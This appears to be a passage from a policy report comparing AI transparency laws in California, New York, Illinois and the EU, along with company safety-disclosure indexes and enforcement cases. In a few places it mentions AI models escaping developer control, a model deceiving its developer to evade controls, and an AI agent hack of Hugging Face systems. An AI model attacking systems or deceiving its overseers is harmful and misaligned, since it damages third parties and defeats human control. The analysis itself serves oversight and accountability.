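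California's maximum fine is $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A state fine is too small to make a developer reveal a valuable secret, although a lawsuit by an attorney general could do much more harm through legal fees and bad publicity.

All three state laws let developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself. A rater could compare those explanations across companies, much as the Stanford reports let readers compare Google's reasons with Anthropic's.

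### What the laws leave out

The state laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws don't require a developer to publish anything about bias, copyright, energy or the people who label its data.

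Comparing SB 53 with the 2025 Stanford results shows where the law asks for more than companies were already giving:

| Disclosure | Companies that made it in 2025, out of 13 | Required by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| How the company protects its model's weights | 8 | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high | 7 | Yes |
| Names of outside evaluators | 5 | No, only how far they were involved |
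| Results of risk tests on release | 4 | Yes, as a summary and for catastrophic risks |
| Results on how well safeguards work | 3 | Not explicitly |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 | No |
| Code and prompts for repeating risk tests | 1 | No |

The summary of risk results is the most valuable item on the list, because only four of the 13 companies published such results on release in 2025. But the summary can be short, since SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, and the law doesn't require particular tests.

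California's law also covers few companies. Its main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. IBM's $10 million model and Writer's cheaper one are almost certainly far below the computation limit, so the main duties probably don't apply to the two companies that scored highest on the Stanford index, at least for those models. Outsiders often can't tell which other companies are covered, because most developers keep the amount of computation secret. Alibaba, for example, has revenue far above $500 million and had no published safety framework in July 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether that breaks the law without knowing how much computation it used.

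All three state laws leave a gap in incident reporting. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer may have to report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into another company's computers and cause expensive damage without its developer having to report it under these laws.

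Officials keep the incident reports they receive confidential and publish anonymous totals once a year. New York's first totals are due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The laws may well help officials respond to an accident, but they won't let a customer compare two developers' safety records.

### Amendments, delays and Washington

New York's law became weaker before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought much of the law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the final version also delayed enforcement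 to January 2027. The state's new office can still add publication requirements, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

Illinois, by contrast, became the first state to require a yearly independent audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The three laws are otherwise so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common state-level model. A developer can write one framework and one report per model for all three states.

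In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring, but it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Two of those dates limit what anyone can conclude so far about the Act's effects. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, and models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2027 deadline applies to every flagship model in the 2025 Stanford index.

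The main threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so blocking one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

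Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A Senate draft would also override state laws, but Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model. Under the Senate draft, the public might see fewer documents while officials gained far more power over what AI companies do.

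### Did companies change what they published?

The safety frameworks are the best place to look for an early effect of legal duties. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines, but it also found that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, between the institute's last two editions. If the law improved the frameworks, grades for them should have risen at the five companies that published longer, fuller ones. They rose at Anthropic and Meta, fell at Google DeepMind and xAI, and stayed the same at OpenAI. Converted to points, the average rose only from 1.90 to 1.94. The comparison could miss a modest improvement, because it covers only five companies and the panels may have differed in strictness. All five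 had also published frameworks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, so the law can't explain why they have one.

The law may even give developers a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and New York and Illinois will be able to do the same. A promise to run five named tests before every release is easier to break, and easier for a prosecutor to check, than a promise to run "appropriate" tests. Lawyers at any company would now advise against a pledge that it might not keep. Anthropic replaced its firm pledge to pause with a conditional one in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the change. Developers' public argument for conditional pauses is about competitors, and OpenAI had made its own commitments conditional before the law existed.

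SB 53 makes this kind of retreat harder to hide. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When xAI dropped its draft framework's capability thresholds in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the law, outsiders discovered the change only by comparing the two versions.

Mistral's case shows that the public may learn little from the European rules. The company is based in Paris and has signed the Code of Practice, yet it came last in the 2026 FLI index and received an F for safety frameworks because it had published none. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, two months before the Commission could impose fines. Mistral may also have written a framework for the AI Office, as the Code requires for a model with systemic risk, but outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished one exists.

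### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had released it without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this, reading the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release, and the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

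Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, told Fortune that a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers. A developer chooses its own safety plan and can change it, so it only has to follow the plan and describe it honestly. The dispute also shows why vague wording protects a company, since OpenAI's defense depended on the interpretation of a sentence it had written.

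A much more serious case followed in the summer, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, claiming that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that he accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety.

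The lawsuit shows that California will act against a leading developer after an accident. It isn't a clean test of whether a disclosure law works, because public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53 and states have long sued companies for deceiving the public. Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a developer yet under the rules described here.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August OpenAI responded to its security incidents by urging California to add rules to SB 53. No developer is known to have responded to a low grade by asking the rater for harder questions. A law also binds competitors, so a company that expects to spend more on safety anyway has a reason to want one.

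Other officials have also become more active. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes growing inquiries into developers' security in October 2026, just as companies began to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. Because these pressures overlap, it will be hard to say which one caused any change in what companies disclose next year.

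### Do companies that sign the Code disclose more?

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on the 2025 Stanford index than those that had not. This difference does not show that the Code raised their scores.

The dates make that unlikely. The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. By then the companies had chosen their flagship models, and those that wrote reports had been asked for them in the spring. Some influence is possible, because companies had seen drafts of the Code since late 2024 and could still add information when they replied to their draft scores. But Wan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to downstream subjects such as usage policies, while the Code mainly covers technical documentation, copyright and safety.

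The companies that signed also differed from the others in ways that affect their scores:

| Companies compared | Average, signed | Average, did not sign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 45.0 (8 companies) | 33.8 (5 companies) | 11.2 |
| Those that wrote their own reports | 56.4 (5) | 48.5 (2) | 7.9 |
| The same, without IBM | 46.8 (4) | 48.5 (2) | −1.8 |
| Those whose reports the Stanford team prepared | 26.0 (3) | 24.0 (3) | 2.0 |

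Companies that wrote their own reports scored much higher, and more of the signatories had done so. Among those companies, the gap between signatories and non-signatories disappears if IBM is excluded. The published figure also counts xAI as a signatory, although it signed only the safety chapter. Counting xAI as a non-signatory would raise the gap to 18.9 points. The gap is weak evidence about the Code because reclassifying one company changes it this much.

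Even a large, stable gap could reflect which companies chose to sign. Meta refused, and companies comfortable with disclosure have less to lose by signing. Researchers could learn more by using the same questions to score each company's last model before the duties began and its first model afterwards.

### Do grades and laws help each other?

Raters can help legislators decide what to require, as the Stanford team says its first index did. They can also point out when a company does only the minimum. California, New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue over these disclosure duties, so enforcement depends on attorneys general who have many other responsibilities. A group that reads every framework and system card can do some of the work of finding violations, as the Midas Project did.

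The laws can also make grades more reliable. Raters usually can't tell whether a company's answers are true and have no way to punish a false one. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban extends beyond the documents the laws require and, on its face, would cover an answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey. A false answer could therefore cost a large developer up to $1 million, and more for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

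Audits could help even more. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the audits in January 2028 and gives auditors access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Raters would then have their first regular outside evidence on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

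These audits have two weaknesses. An auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, and a developer with an undemanding framework can comply easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans financial ties between the two and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. Illinois did not adopt random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund or rechecks, which were all tested in Gujarat.

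Money is a problem even for investigators who want to be independent. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did some of the work with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. By early September, California's legislature had passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent bodies to test the most advanced models. The EU took a more public approach in June, appointing 60 independent experts.

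A law can also make a grade less useful if companies treat the legal minimum as enough. Suppose there are ten useful facts about safety, and four developers disclose different numbers of them. A new law then requires five:

| Developer | Before the law | After, if leaders stay open | After, if leaders do the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 |
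| Average | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |

In the last column, the public knows more about the two most secretive developers and less about the other two, and the average is unchanged. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Chile's food makers aimed just below the limits. So far there is no evidence that AI developers have reduced their disclosures to the minimum in SB 53. Leading developers were already disclosing less about some subjects in 2025, before the law took effect.

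A rater can reduce this risk by giving credit only for what goes beyond the law. The FLI index comes close to doing the opposite when it includes the EU's Code of Practice among its indicators, along with international commitments such as the one made in Seoul. Signing the Code was informative in 2025, when Meta refused. But it is weaker evidence of what a company will tell the public, since a signatory can send most of its safety documents only to the AI Office.

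Agreements between governments could extend a minimum standard to countries that have no such law. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, human oversight, and beneficial uses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a dedicated AI law.

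The compact is still a proposal. Its value for transparency will depend on whether governments require developers to disclose incidents to the public or only to officials, and whether they let developers choose who checks them. The American and European laws differ on both points.
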